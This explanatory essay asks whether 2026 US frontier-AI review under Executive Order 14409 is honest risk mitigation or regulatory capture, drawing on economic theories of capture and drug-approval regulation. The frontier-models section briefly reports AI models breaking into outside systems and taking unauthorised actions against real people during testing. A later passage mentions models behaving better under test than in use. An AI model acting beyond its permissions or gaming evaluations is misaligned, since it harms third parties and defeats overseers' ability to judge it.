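# When Does Government Regulation of Frontier AI Count as Good-Faith Risk Mitigation Rather Than Capture?

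## What is regulatory capture, and why is it suspected in frontier AI regulation?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Scholars developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and oil. Commentators have raised concerns about it in AI regulation since at least 2023. Those concerns intensified in 2026, when the United States government began to examine the most capable AI models before their release and to help decide who may use them first. These powers can prevent serious harm, but they can also shelter large companies from competition, and officials can use them to reward friends or punish enemies.

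Good-faith risk mitigation is regulation that officials adopt to reduce a real risk and design for that purpose, even if they make mistakes or some firms profit. Outside observers have trouble telling it from capture because a captured rule and a good-faith one can have the same wording and benefit the same firms.

### Frontier models and their risks

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. President Donald Trump came into office in 2025 promising to free them from government constraints. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) that the administration changed course because of a class of models that can find flaws in software with great speed and precision. Anthropic's Mythos was the first, and the company withheld it from the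 public on safety grounds.

A model that can find software flaws helps both defenders, who repair them, and attackers, who exploit them. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares such models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which governments already control because they have both civilian and military uses. Models have also caused trouble without a malicious user. Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that by August 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models broke into another organisation's systems during safety testing. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions that two models took against real people and organisations during its evaluations. It had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards,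 so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the danger is clearly more than a pretext for regulation.

Advocates of AI safety also warn of mass unemployment and even human extinction, but the American measures of 2026 respond mainly to the narrower concern about computer security.

### From the public interest to capture

On the older account, governments regulate to correct market failures, cases in which private dealings leave people worse off than they need be. For example, if someone uses an AI model in a cyberattack on a hospital, the patients are harmed even though they never bought the model, and neither its maker nor the attacker bears their losses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit Stigler's article with undermining the belief that regulation arises solely to correct such failures.

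*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, argued that regulation is, as a rule, acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Because the state can lawfully coerce and private firms cannot, an industry may want four things from it: cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and fixed prices. Cash is less useful to existing firms because new firms will enter the industry and claim a share, whereas control over entry keeps the gains among the firms already there. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938, and to interstate trucking, where the number of licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

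Stigler thought voters put up with this partly because holding a ballot on every question would be too expensive. They instead give wide discretion to representatives, whom industries can influence. He thought a direct and informed vote would have rejected the oil import quotas, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year.

Stigler argued that political decisions give small firms more weight than the market does, so the biggest firms don't always win. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 per cent. His central thesis has held up less well, and a ProMarket retrospective fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers now treat his theory and regulatory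 capture as the same idea.

Later scholars have narrowed the claim and made it easier to test. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. This definition excludes lobbying that leads to a good rule and bad rules that no company sought. Wei and colleagues add that some industry involvement is desirable, since regulators need technical knowledge that the companies hold. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard, requiring evidence that the industry knowingly acted to shift regulation away from the public interest and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

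Both versions depend on knowing what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes one workable benchmark, the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An agency that drifts from its statute under industry pressure may then be captured. This benchmark is largely missing for the federal review of frontier models because Congress has passed no law that states the review's purpose, so critics and defenders each use their own idea of the public interest.

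Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express as an inequality in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss from capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is weak if the regulation is still worth having after subtracting C, and strong if B − K − C < η. For example, suppose B is 10, K is 4 and η is 0. If C is 3, capture is weak and the sensible response is to repair the regulation. If C is 7, capture is strong and the public would do better to scrap the regulation or start again. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

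### Too strict for rivals, or too weak for the public

Stigler's examples concern rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture and distinguish it from corrosive capture, in which firms get regulation weakened, left unenforced or removed. Their examples include federal bank regulators who, in the 1990s and early 2000s, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think corrosive capture is now probably more common. Modern health, safety and environmental rules apply to many industries, and most firms would rather pay less to comply than help design a barrier to entry.

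Wei and colleagues noted in 2024 that most AI commentators who speak of regulatory capture mean the kind that creates barriers to entry. Members of the Trump administration later made the same accusation. Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, as Platformer recalled in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*.

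Company behaviour offers mixed evidence of capture. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two rivals want similar federal policies. Open (or open-weight) models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them, compete with the closed products that both companies sell. A joint campaign against them is what Stigler would have predicted. In Massachusetts, however, the companies endorsed different versions of a bill. Anthropic endorsed one with independent testing every six months, public reports and penalties that the state's attorney general could seek. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those provisions. Someone looking only for barriers to entry would examine Anthropic's choice and overlook OpenAI's. Neither endorsement amounts to capture unless the resulting law serves the public badly.

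### Four cases that look alike

A rule that benefits some firms may still be good-faith regulation. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band. This helped existing stations by limiting room for competitors, and later writers attributed the decision to the stations' quiet influence. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found essentially no evidence of such influence, according to Moss and Carpenter. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

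Industry capture can be visible in the details of a rule. In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Road wear doesn't explain the difference, because a heavy truck does the same damage however many stations it serves. Stigler called the railways' involvement in such rules incontrovertible.

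Favouritism occurs when officials use regulation to help chosen firms or hurt disfavoured ones, whether or not any company asked them to. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) cites a 1982 study which found that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was less likely to act against firms headquartered in the districts of congressmen on its oversight committees. Yandle was then the commission's executive director. This correlation could have other explanations, but it is what we would expect if the commission wanted to please its overseers. Officials can abuse regulation in the same way to retaliate against a firm, and some critics think they did so in June 2026, when the government took action that led Anthropic to shut down its Fable 5 model.

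The remaining possibility is honest error. Regulators required carmakers to fit catalytic converters to reduce emissions. The converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more than leaded, so some drivers used leaded fuel to save money. This ruined the converters and, according to Yandle, caused more air pollution than slightly modified engines would have. That could have happened without anyone intending it. But Yandle came to doubt that costly rules are usually mistakes. Regulators also want to limit the effort of enforcement and avoid angering legislators, and a uniform rule that is wasteful for society may help them do so.

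Honest regulation counts as good faith even when it is mistaken, however much harm the mistake does. Capture and favouritism do not, and they need different remedies. Limits on lobbying may restrain an industry that is buying influence, but they do nothing about an official who is acting on a grudge.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

People can also support the same rule for good and bad motives. Yandle called this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the supporters of American laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that social regulation needs both groups to last, because the Baptists make the moral case and the bootleggers help fund the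 politics. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to.

The two groups' interests differ on the details of regulation. Bootleggers would never have backed a ban on Sunday drinking, since they wanted fewer sellers and just as many drinkers. Yandle's best example is a 1977 change to American clean-air law that required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, expensive devices that clean the exhaust, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the East, because power stations now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the West. A limit on emissions would have let each station choose how to comply. Yandle therefore treats mandatory technologies and exemptions for existing plants as signs that bootleggers have influenced a rule.

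The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established laboratories as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are sincere but argues that the rules they ask for will impose costs on smaller firms, with the same result as if the industry had lobbied for them directly. That last step goes too far, because self-interested support doesn't prove that a rule is bad. Under the two-part definition, the rule must also fail the public. The theory is more useful for showing where to look for capture. Advocates care that somebody competent tests dangerous models, while an established company may care more about who pays for the tests, which existing products are exempt and how long newcomers must wait.

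### Executive Order 14409

In American frontier AI policy, those details begin with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government computer systems. Section 3 covers the release of frontier models and gives officials 60 days to set up the arrangements.

Section 3(a) of the order requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't entitle anyone to see them.

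Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework with three elements:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
- They can work with the government to select the trusted partners, the organisations that will use the model before its general release.

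The 30 days run before the partners get access, and the partners get access before the public does. The stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help with cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

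Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory requirement for licensing, preclearance or permits. Officials can still use powers they hold under other laws, as they did with export controls in the Fable 5 case. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* dates that action to ten days after the order. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Most executive orders include this clause, so its presence is not a sign of bad faith. But it means that a developer that objects to its classification, or a company left off the list of partners, cannot sue on the basis of the order alone.

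Industry influenced the text of the order. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Trump declined to sign that draft on 21 May, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, and the final order allows 30. The influence was in the direction of corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation. But calling it capture would require showing that 30 days is too short for a proper examination, and the order did not adopt the 14 days that some in industry wanted.

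### Why critics suspect the arrangement

Most of the suspicion concerns what followed. The administration finished the framework in August, went through it with a handful of large companies and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked for it to be published, as The Next Web reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Companies compete for trusted-partner status without knowing how officials choose partners, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

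A second worry is de facto licensing, where a system is voluntary on paper but firms need government consent to release a model. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress describes it in much the same terms. CNBC's sources said in July that the companies' lists of early users would now need explicit government approval, which goes further than the joint selection the order provides for. An official replied, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, that participation is voluntary and that the government does not approve releases. The White House also said that it had neither approved nor disapproved an OpenAI release. Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026),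 nevertheless judged that companies still need to keep the government happy.

None of this yet establishes capture. Secrecy gives large companies an opportunity, and they have an obvious motive, but nobody has shown that they asked for a secret framework. Officials might also have classified a cyber threshold to hide it from foreign attackers. It is also unclear who would benefit. Nolan's sources said that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Avoiding review might help the makers of those models catch up, or they might lose customers to closed models that look "government-approved". An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, complains of favouritism but in the same sentence grants the administration "clearly good intentions".

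### Four proposed conditions

Because motives are hard to see, one approach is to look for features that an honest regulatory regime would have and a dishonest one would avoid. Different participants in the debate have raised four such features.

One safeguard is public standards and a right of appeal. Londoño wants officials to publish reasons for any restriction and let industry and scientists contest them, arguing that officials who must explain their decisions have less room to act arbitrarily. Another safeguard is equal treatment of companies. This would rule out briefing only some competitors on the rules, as well as biased enforcement, which Wei and colleagues list as a possible outcome of capture.

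A trusted partner may have sound security reasons for using a model first and still gain a commercial lead over a rival that waits. Compensation for early access would require the regime to offset that lead in some way. The last condition is open access to compute, the chips and processing capacity that developers need to train and run models. A small laboratory without chips cannot compete, however fair the release rules are. Wei and colleagues recommend publicly funded AI infrastructure because governments and independent researchers with their own technical capacity depend less on what companies tell them.

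A condition's diagnostic value depends on how much more often honest regimes meet it than captured or partisan ones do. If eight in ten honest regimes published their standards and four in ten captured ones did, publication would double the odds that a given regime was honest. If both kinds published equally often, publication would not help an observer tell them apart. The conditions also focus on barriers and favours, so a regime that industry had weakened could easily satisfy most of them by publishing a standard that every model passes and applying it to every company alike.

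## How can capture be told apart from honest regulation that happens to help large firms?

Regulation almost always leaves some firms better off than others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them, and probably a trade association that represents them. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, called this "the lurking danger of tautology". Large firms are especially likely to benefit because they can spread compliance costs over more sales and survive delays that would ruin a start-up. Their gains alone are therefore weak evidence of capture.

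### What a charge of capture must prove

Stigler, who thought that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, took such gains more seriously. He advised scholars to deduce a law's intended effects from its actual ones, and many did. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to an American workplace standard on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed that they now valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that the standard might equally have survived because of inertia, the many obstacles to changing American law, or public support.

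They ask three things of anyone who alleges capture. The first is a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that critics could show to be false. "Regulation should serve the people" fails because no evidence could count against it. For frontier AI, the account might be that government testing should reduce successful cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and utilities without delaying models longer than the testers need. People can dispute that aim, and researchers can check whether a policy serves it.

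The accuser should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, which requires a baseline. For example, the draft of Executive Order 14409 set a period of 90 days, and the final order set 30. The draft could serve as the baseline, but only if 90 days was a sensible period. Lastly, the accuser should show that the industry acted on purpose and that its efforts plausibly made an appreciable difference.

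Most accusations lack this last kind of evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

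Closer study sometimes finds causes besides industry influence. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many commentators described the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, as captured. Moss and Carpenter report that Christopher Carrigan found pressure in the industry's favour also came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that were hard to reconcile. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied mine safety enforcement and found that political appointees had a measurable effect beyond the industry's influence. Carpenter (2014) notes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a correlation between what an industry wants and what it gets can also arise because the public wants the same thing.

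This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. Companies rarely write down an intention to harm the public. The standard also fits favouritism badly, since an official who acts on a grudge needs no help from industry. Evidence of favouritism must concern the official's own motive, which courts have separate tests to detect. The standard suits scholars, who can wait decades for archives to open, but legislators and voters have to judge a regime while it is operating, usually on inconclusive evidence.

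### How an honest regulator can favour large firms

The standard is strict because large firms can do well even under regulators that are not captured. Carpenter (2004) showed this in *Protection without Capture*. His main example was the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. He imagined an industry in which no firm has political influence or makes better products than its rivals, and found that larger and older firms would still get better treatment because of how a regulator learns.

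Each product in Carpenter's model has a danger, μ, which is the number of people it would harm over a given period. The regulator cannot see μ. It knows only that danger varies from product to product around an average m, with variance s. It then watches trials, in which the harm observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where z(t) is random noise and σ is the amount of noise in the trials. If the trials have recorded total harm x by time t, the regulator's best estimate of the danger is

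(m/s + x/σ²) ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

and its remaining uncertainty is

S(t) = 1 ÷ (1/s + t/σ²).

As an invented example, suppose m is 10 and s and σ² are both 4. If the trials record 6 cases of harm in the first year, the estimate falls from 10 to 8 and the uncertainty from 4 to 2. If harm continues at that rate for two more years, the estimate falls to 7 and the uncertainty to 1. Each further year reduces the regulator's uncertainty by less than the year before.

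Approval brings the regulator a political benefit, A. This depends on how many patients have the disease, how well they and their allies organise, and what treatments they already have. Delay is costly because patients and firms complain. But approval is close to irreversible, since a regulator that recalls a bad product cannot recover the reputation it lost by approving it. If δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future, a simple comparison of costs and benefits would favour approval as soon as the estimated danger fell below δA. Carpenter proves that the regulator does better to hold out for a lower figure:

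η(t) = δA − [S(t)² ÷ 2σ²] × F″

Here F is the value to the regulator of being able to continue the review, and F″ measures how sharply that value curves as the estimated danger changes. The whole term after the minus sign is the value of waiting for more information. If δA is 8 and waiting is worth 1.5, the estimated danger has to drop to 6.5 before the regulator approves. As uncertainty shrinks, the value of waiting falls and the threshold rises towards δA. The regulator in this model waits because it might learn something, not because it is especially afraid of risk.

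Large firms gain an advantage from being familiar to the regulator. In Carpenter's model, a product's danger depends partly on how careful the firm is. The regulator is most uncertain about this part when it has never dealt with the firm, and less uncertain with every product the firm submits. It therefore begins its next review of a company with thirty past applications with less uncertainty, and the company faces an easier threshold for approval. Among products that are eventually approved, the company's get through sooner on average than a newcomer's, even if the two firms are equally careful. A familiar firm with a somewhat worse than average safety record can also win approval sooner than an unknown one, provided the record isn't too bad and the approval comes early in the review.

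Early entrants gain a different advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a treatment stop pressing the regulator for another. Suppose every drug for a disease cures half the people who take it. Out of 100 patients, the first drug cures 50, the second cures 25 of the rest, and the third cures 12 or 13. Political demand for approval falls each time, and most sharply between the first drug and the second. A later drug can therefore be better and still wait longer for approval. Leaving aside other drugs that the regulator expects soon, a second drug that cures 80 per cent would help only 40 of the remaining 50 patients, fewer than the first drug helped. Large firms can usually afford to enter new markets first, so they benefit more.

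Some evidence supports the odd-sounding assumption about patients. AIDS activists put heavy pressure on the FDA while it was reviewing a new drug, ddI, but they protested the price of an existing drug, AZT, by chaining themselves inside the New York Stock Exchange instead.

Finally, a regulator that learns from trials will almost never approve anything quickly. A large firm can survive the wait, while a small one may run out of money or lose its investors. The delay hurts small firms even when the regulator takes equally long over every firm's products.

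This does not rule out capture. In the same model, a firm with political clout benefits more from entering early, so honest learning and improper influence can reinforce each other. Carpenter also takes the flow of applications as given, although in practice firms decide what to submit. He argues that the regulator would still face real uncertainty if firms' choices were taken into account, because if strict review led them to submit only good products, the regulator could safely relax, and firms would then start submitting bad ones. The familiarity result also depends on the agency remembering what it has learned. High staff turnover would erase some of that knowledge, though it might hurt well-known companies least, because new officials would already have heard of them.

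### Telling a learning regulator from a captured one

Researchers can test Carpenter's argument because a learning regulator and a captured one should behave differently in several measurable ways.

If familiarity explains the advantage of large firms, the advantage should shrink or disappear when researchers compare firms that have submitted the same number of products. If size still matters as much, capture becomes more plausible. A regulator that learns should also respond to a firm's safety record, which the theory of capture doesn't require. The head start for early entrants should be greatest where consumers are well organised if the regulator is learning, whereas under capture it should depend on how well producers are organised.

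The drug data that Carpenter cites fit the learning account fairly well. Mary Olson found that among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, companies with more employees and more applications got faster decisions. The US General Accounting Office found in 1995 that frequent applicants had shorter reviews. But companies with many applications are also large, so these findings don't separate the effect of experience from the effect of size. Carpenter said in 2004 that the comparison holding past submissions constant was still under way.

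The same comparison of review times would be useful for frontier AI. Officials who have tested several models from OpenAI or Anthropic will know how those companies document their work and which safeguards they use, so they may need less time to review the next model than a first submission from an unknown laboratory. If familiarity is the reason, a newcomer's second and third models should go through faster than its first. If the gap between newcomers and established companies stayed the same after many submissions, or followed campaign donations or public quarrels with the White House, it would need another explanation.

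The early-entrant result applies less easily to AI. Carpenter tailored it to diseases, each with its own patients and short list of treatments. General-purpose AI models don't have separate markets like these, and a bank that already uses one model may still press for access to a better one.

### Approval regulation for frontier AI

Gary Marcus, a retired professor and AI commentator, told Congress in 2023 that it should create something like the FDA for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what that would involve. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product before a further step, such as release, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on rigorous tests because it needs the results for its decision, and firms test more than they otherwise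 would because they need the approval.

The veto also affects how firms behave between decisions. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable one depends on approvals it has yet to receive. It has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the regulator, whether or not the regulator is honest. Frontier AI companies also replace their products often, so their eagerness to cooperate with a nominally voluntary review is poor evidence either that they control it or that they think it is fair.

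Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation would work well for frontier AI as it stood in 2024. The FDA regulates a molecule, which stays the same after approval. Customers can alter an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software, and thieves can copy it before its maker releases it. Drug regulators know most of the ways a medicine can go wrong, such as by damaging the liver, and can estimate how often each will happen. Nobody had a comparable list for AI. Tests of a model's behaviour could mislead if, for instance, the model had seen the test questions in training or behaved better under test than in use. A national regulator would also struggle to control development abroad.

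Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its demands. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study those drugs further. Frontier AI developers were less used to supervision than drug companies and disclosed less. Carpenter and Ezell compare the developers with American banks, which report hundreds of indicators every quarter to a government that employs more than 60,000 examiners.

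Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation. The FDA's powers grew over decades. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and a 1962 law required proof that a drug worked. Officials might likewise learn from lighter AI rules how to write better ones, although Carpenter and Ezell recognise that this gradual approach is dangerous if the first serious failure is catastrophic.

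Some of the obstacles are smaller for the American review set up in 2026. The review under Executive Order 14409 covers how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, which is easier to test than whether it might cause some unknown kind of catastrophe. But the order gives officials no formal veto, so it is not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it. Without a veto, enforcement is harder. Capture is also harder to detect, because informal pressure leaves much less of a record than formal decisions, which researchers can count and time.

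They also find that approval regulation may work best in an oligopoly, because officials can keep track of a few large companies, and those companies can afford compliance departments. An honest regulator might therefore be comfortable with a concentrated industry, or design its procedures around the few companies it knows, just as a captured regulator would. Small groups of firms can also organise to lobby more easily, so the conditions that make this kind of regulation practical also make capture more likely.

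### Who has the information

A regulator that depends on companies for its facts may help them without intending to. Economists have described two ways this can happen, and they have different implications for identifying who is at fault.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, in *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1991), modelled a legislature that relies on an agency for information about a firm. Suppose the firm can carry out a public project at a cost of either 10 or 14, and only the firm knows which. A legislature that wants the project in either case has to pay 14, so a low-cost firm makes a profit of 4. When the agency investigates, it sometimes finds proof that the cost is 10 and sometimes finds nothing. It can hide proof but not invent it.

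An honest report would cost the low-cost firm 4, so the firm would offer the agency favours worth up to 4, such as a well-paid job later, to keep it quiet. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for damaging reports. It can also reduce what the firm stands to gain from silence, for example by reimbursing its actual costs instead of paying a fixed price, but a firm that gets its costs back has less reason to keep them down. In this account, fear of capture weakens firms' incentives even if nobody ever pays a bribe.

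The model also shows why outsiders find capture hard to see. An honest agency whose search fails and a captured agency that hides what it found both report that they found nothing. Outsiders face the same problem when an AI testing body declares an AI model harmless. The remedy is to let someone else search too, so that an agency that hides a result risks exposure. Carpenter and Moss complain that Laffont and Tirole's later book on the subject offers no empirical test of the theory, and the model is more useful for explaining how capture could work than for showing how often it happens.

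Nolan McCarty has studied a simpler kind of dependence, with no hidden deal. When an activity is very complex, officials may need specialist knowledge that only the industry has, and their decisions may then favour the industry even though they are trying to serve the public. Moss and Carpenter summarise his conclusion that such regulation can still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. They add that officials can sometimes overcome the complexity, as American drug regulation has produced information that helps them do so.

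Frontier AI fits McCarty's description closely. The companies build the models, run most of the tests and know which results they left out. If officials adopt a company's test as the official one, they may have been bribed or persuaded, or they may have had no other test to use. The best evidence is what they do once an alternative exists. An agency that wants to be independent will hire its own experts and try tests the companies didn't suggest, while a captured agency has little reason to do either.

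### Are AI safety rules especially prone to capture?

Metcalf argued in the journal *AI & Society* in 2025 that they are. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a similar case against laws written for particular technologies. A few large companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. Agencies also lack expertise and turn to the industry for guidance. Dickinson expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and would rely instead on general laws about fraud, negligence and contracts, which judges adapt case by case.

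Parts of this fit frontier AI well. There are few leading developers, they know more than the officials who examine them, and the review applies only to their industry. Because it covers a single industry, the review is more like the old airline and trucking rules than like modern pollution rules, which cover many industries at once.

But AI regulation does not seem especially prone to capture when compared with drug regulation. Drug regulators also oversee a technical product made by a limited number of powerful companies, and they depend on those companies for data. Yet the case studies in Carpenter and Moss's book found capture at the FDA to be far from complete, and Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, describes capture of its medical-device regulation as weak. AI companies also do not always want the same rules, and safety advocates follow the details closely enough to object when a rule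 is weakened.

Dickinson's remedy is also incomplete, because courts usually act after someone has been harmed, too late to prevent a model from helping to shut down a hospital. And if companies use their greater knowledge to keep rules weak, having no specific rules gives them what they wanted. The argument justifies some initial suspicion of AI safety rules, but it cannot show that any particular rule is the product of capture, because honest rules are made under the same conditions.

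### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines until 1978, shows how much fair procedure can coexist with a closed market. An airline needed a certificate from the Board to fly a route between states. The U.S. Supreme Court's *CAB v. State Airlines, Inc* (1950) describes how the Board combined 45 applications from 25 airlines, held hearings, and made findings of fact about which new routes the area needed and who could serve them best. State Airlines, which lost to Piedmont Aviation, challenged the decision in a federal appeals court in *State Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, and the dispute then went to the Supreme Court.

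So applicants had a hearing, a reasoned decision and access to the courts. Some small airlines, including Piedmont, did get in. But Stigler's observation about the trunk airlines, the large carriers on the main routes, still held in 1978. According to FindLaw, no new trunk airline had emerged by then, six of the original sixteen had disappeared, and the remaining ten had 90 per cent of the market.

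A regulator's need to learn about applicants can explain delay, but it does not easily explain forty years without a single success. In Carpenter's model, an unfamiliar applicant waits longer, but the regulator eventually approves a product whose true danger is low enough. Demand was also growing fast, so the existing airlines had probably not already met it in the way the first drug for a disease might. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, put the industry's growth at 12.7 per cent a year from 1946 to 1974, against 3.5 per cent for the American economy. He also cited evidence that regulation let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100 per cent more than they otherwise could have.

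Carpenter and Moss think the Board comes closer than any other American agency to meeting their full standard of proof, but they say evidence that the airlines deliberately brought the policy about "remains elusive". Jordan noted that the airlines' profits were not consistently high despite the high fares, so if the Board was protecting them, much of the benefit was lost or went to someone else. By the end, the airlines certainly wanted to keep the system. A panel discussion in the archive of the Cato Institute (1977) lists most of the major regulated carriers, along with organised labour, as opponents of reform. But this doesn't show that the airlines caused the policy, and the officials may have sincerely believed that new competitors would bankrupt the old ones.

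The Board also helped make the case against its own policy, which an agency wholly in the airlines' service would be unlikely to do. After Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the policy in 1975, the Board set up a review committee that recommended deregulation, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. On 24 October 1978, President Jimmy Carter signed the law that ended the old system (Keller, 2018, *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*).

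The Board's procedures did little to reveal the problem. A judge reviewing one certificate can ask whether the Board had the legal power to award it and evidence for its choice, but the case against the Board rested on a pattern across decades, which no single appeal put before a court. Carpenter writes in ProMarket that courts are badly placed to decide when an industry's influence amounts to capture. Donald Baker, a Justice Department official, told the Senate in 1975 that the trouble lay in the Board's broad discretion and how it had used it. Hearings and written findings had left that discretion largely intact.

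### How much a condition can tell us

People who must judge a regime without the evidence a historian would have can still ask how much a given feature of it should change their minds. The arithmetic is simple, and it explains why the Board's hearings were so uninformative. The percentages below are invented, because nobody has counted how often honest and captured regimes meet any of the proposed conditions.

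In a hypothetical group of 200 regulatory regimes, 100 are honest and 100 are captured, so an observer who knows nothing else about a regime gives it a 50 per cent chance of being honest. If 80 of the honest regimes and 60 of the captured ones hold public hearings, then 80 of the 140 regimes with hearings are honest. Learning that a regime holds hearings therefore raises the observer's confidence that it is honest from 50 to 57 per cent.

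Now take a feature that captured regimes have reason to avoid, such as regularly licensing strong new competitors. Suppose that 40 of the honest regimes and only 5 of the captured ones do this. If a regime has the feature, confidence that it is honest rises to 89 per cent, because 40 of the 45 regimes with the feature are honest. If it lacks the feature, confidence falls only to 39 per cent, because 60 honest regimes lack it along with 95 captured ones. Those honest regimes may lack it because no strong competitor has applied.

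| Invented example | Honest regimes that meet it | Captured regimes that meet it | Confidence in good faith if met | Confidence if not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hearings | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Licensing strong new competitors | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

In general, if p is the initial probability that a regime is honest, and honest and captured regimes meet the condition with probabilities h and c, then the probability of honesty once the condition is met is

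ph ÷ [ph + (1 − p)c].

A condition's diagnostic value is the ratio of h to c, which is 1.3 for hearings and 8 for licensing competitors. A condition that most honest regimes fail can therefore still be very informative when a regime meets it.

The table also shows that failing a condition can be stronger evidence than meeting it. Holding hearings raises confidence by only 7 points, but failing to hold them lowers it by 17, because most honest regimes hold them. A critic can therefore reasonably object to missing hearings without treating hearings as strong evidence of good faith.

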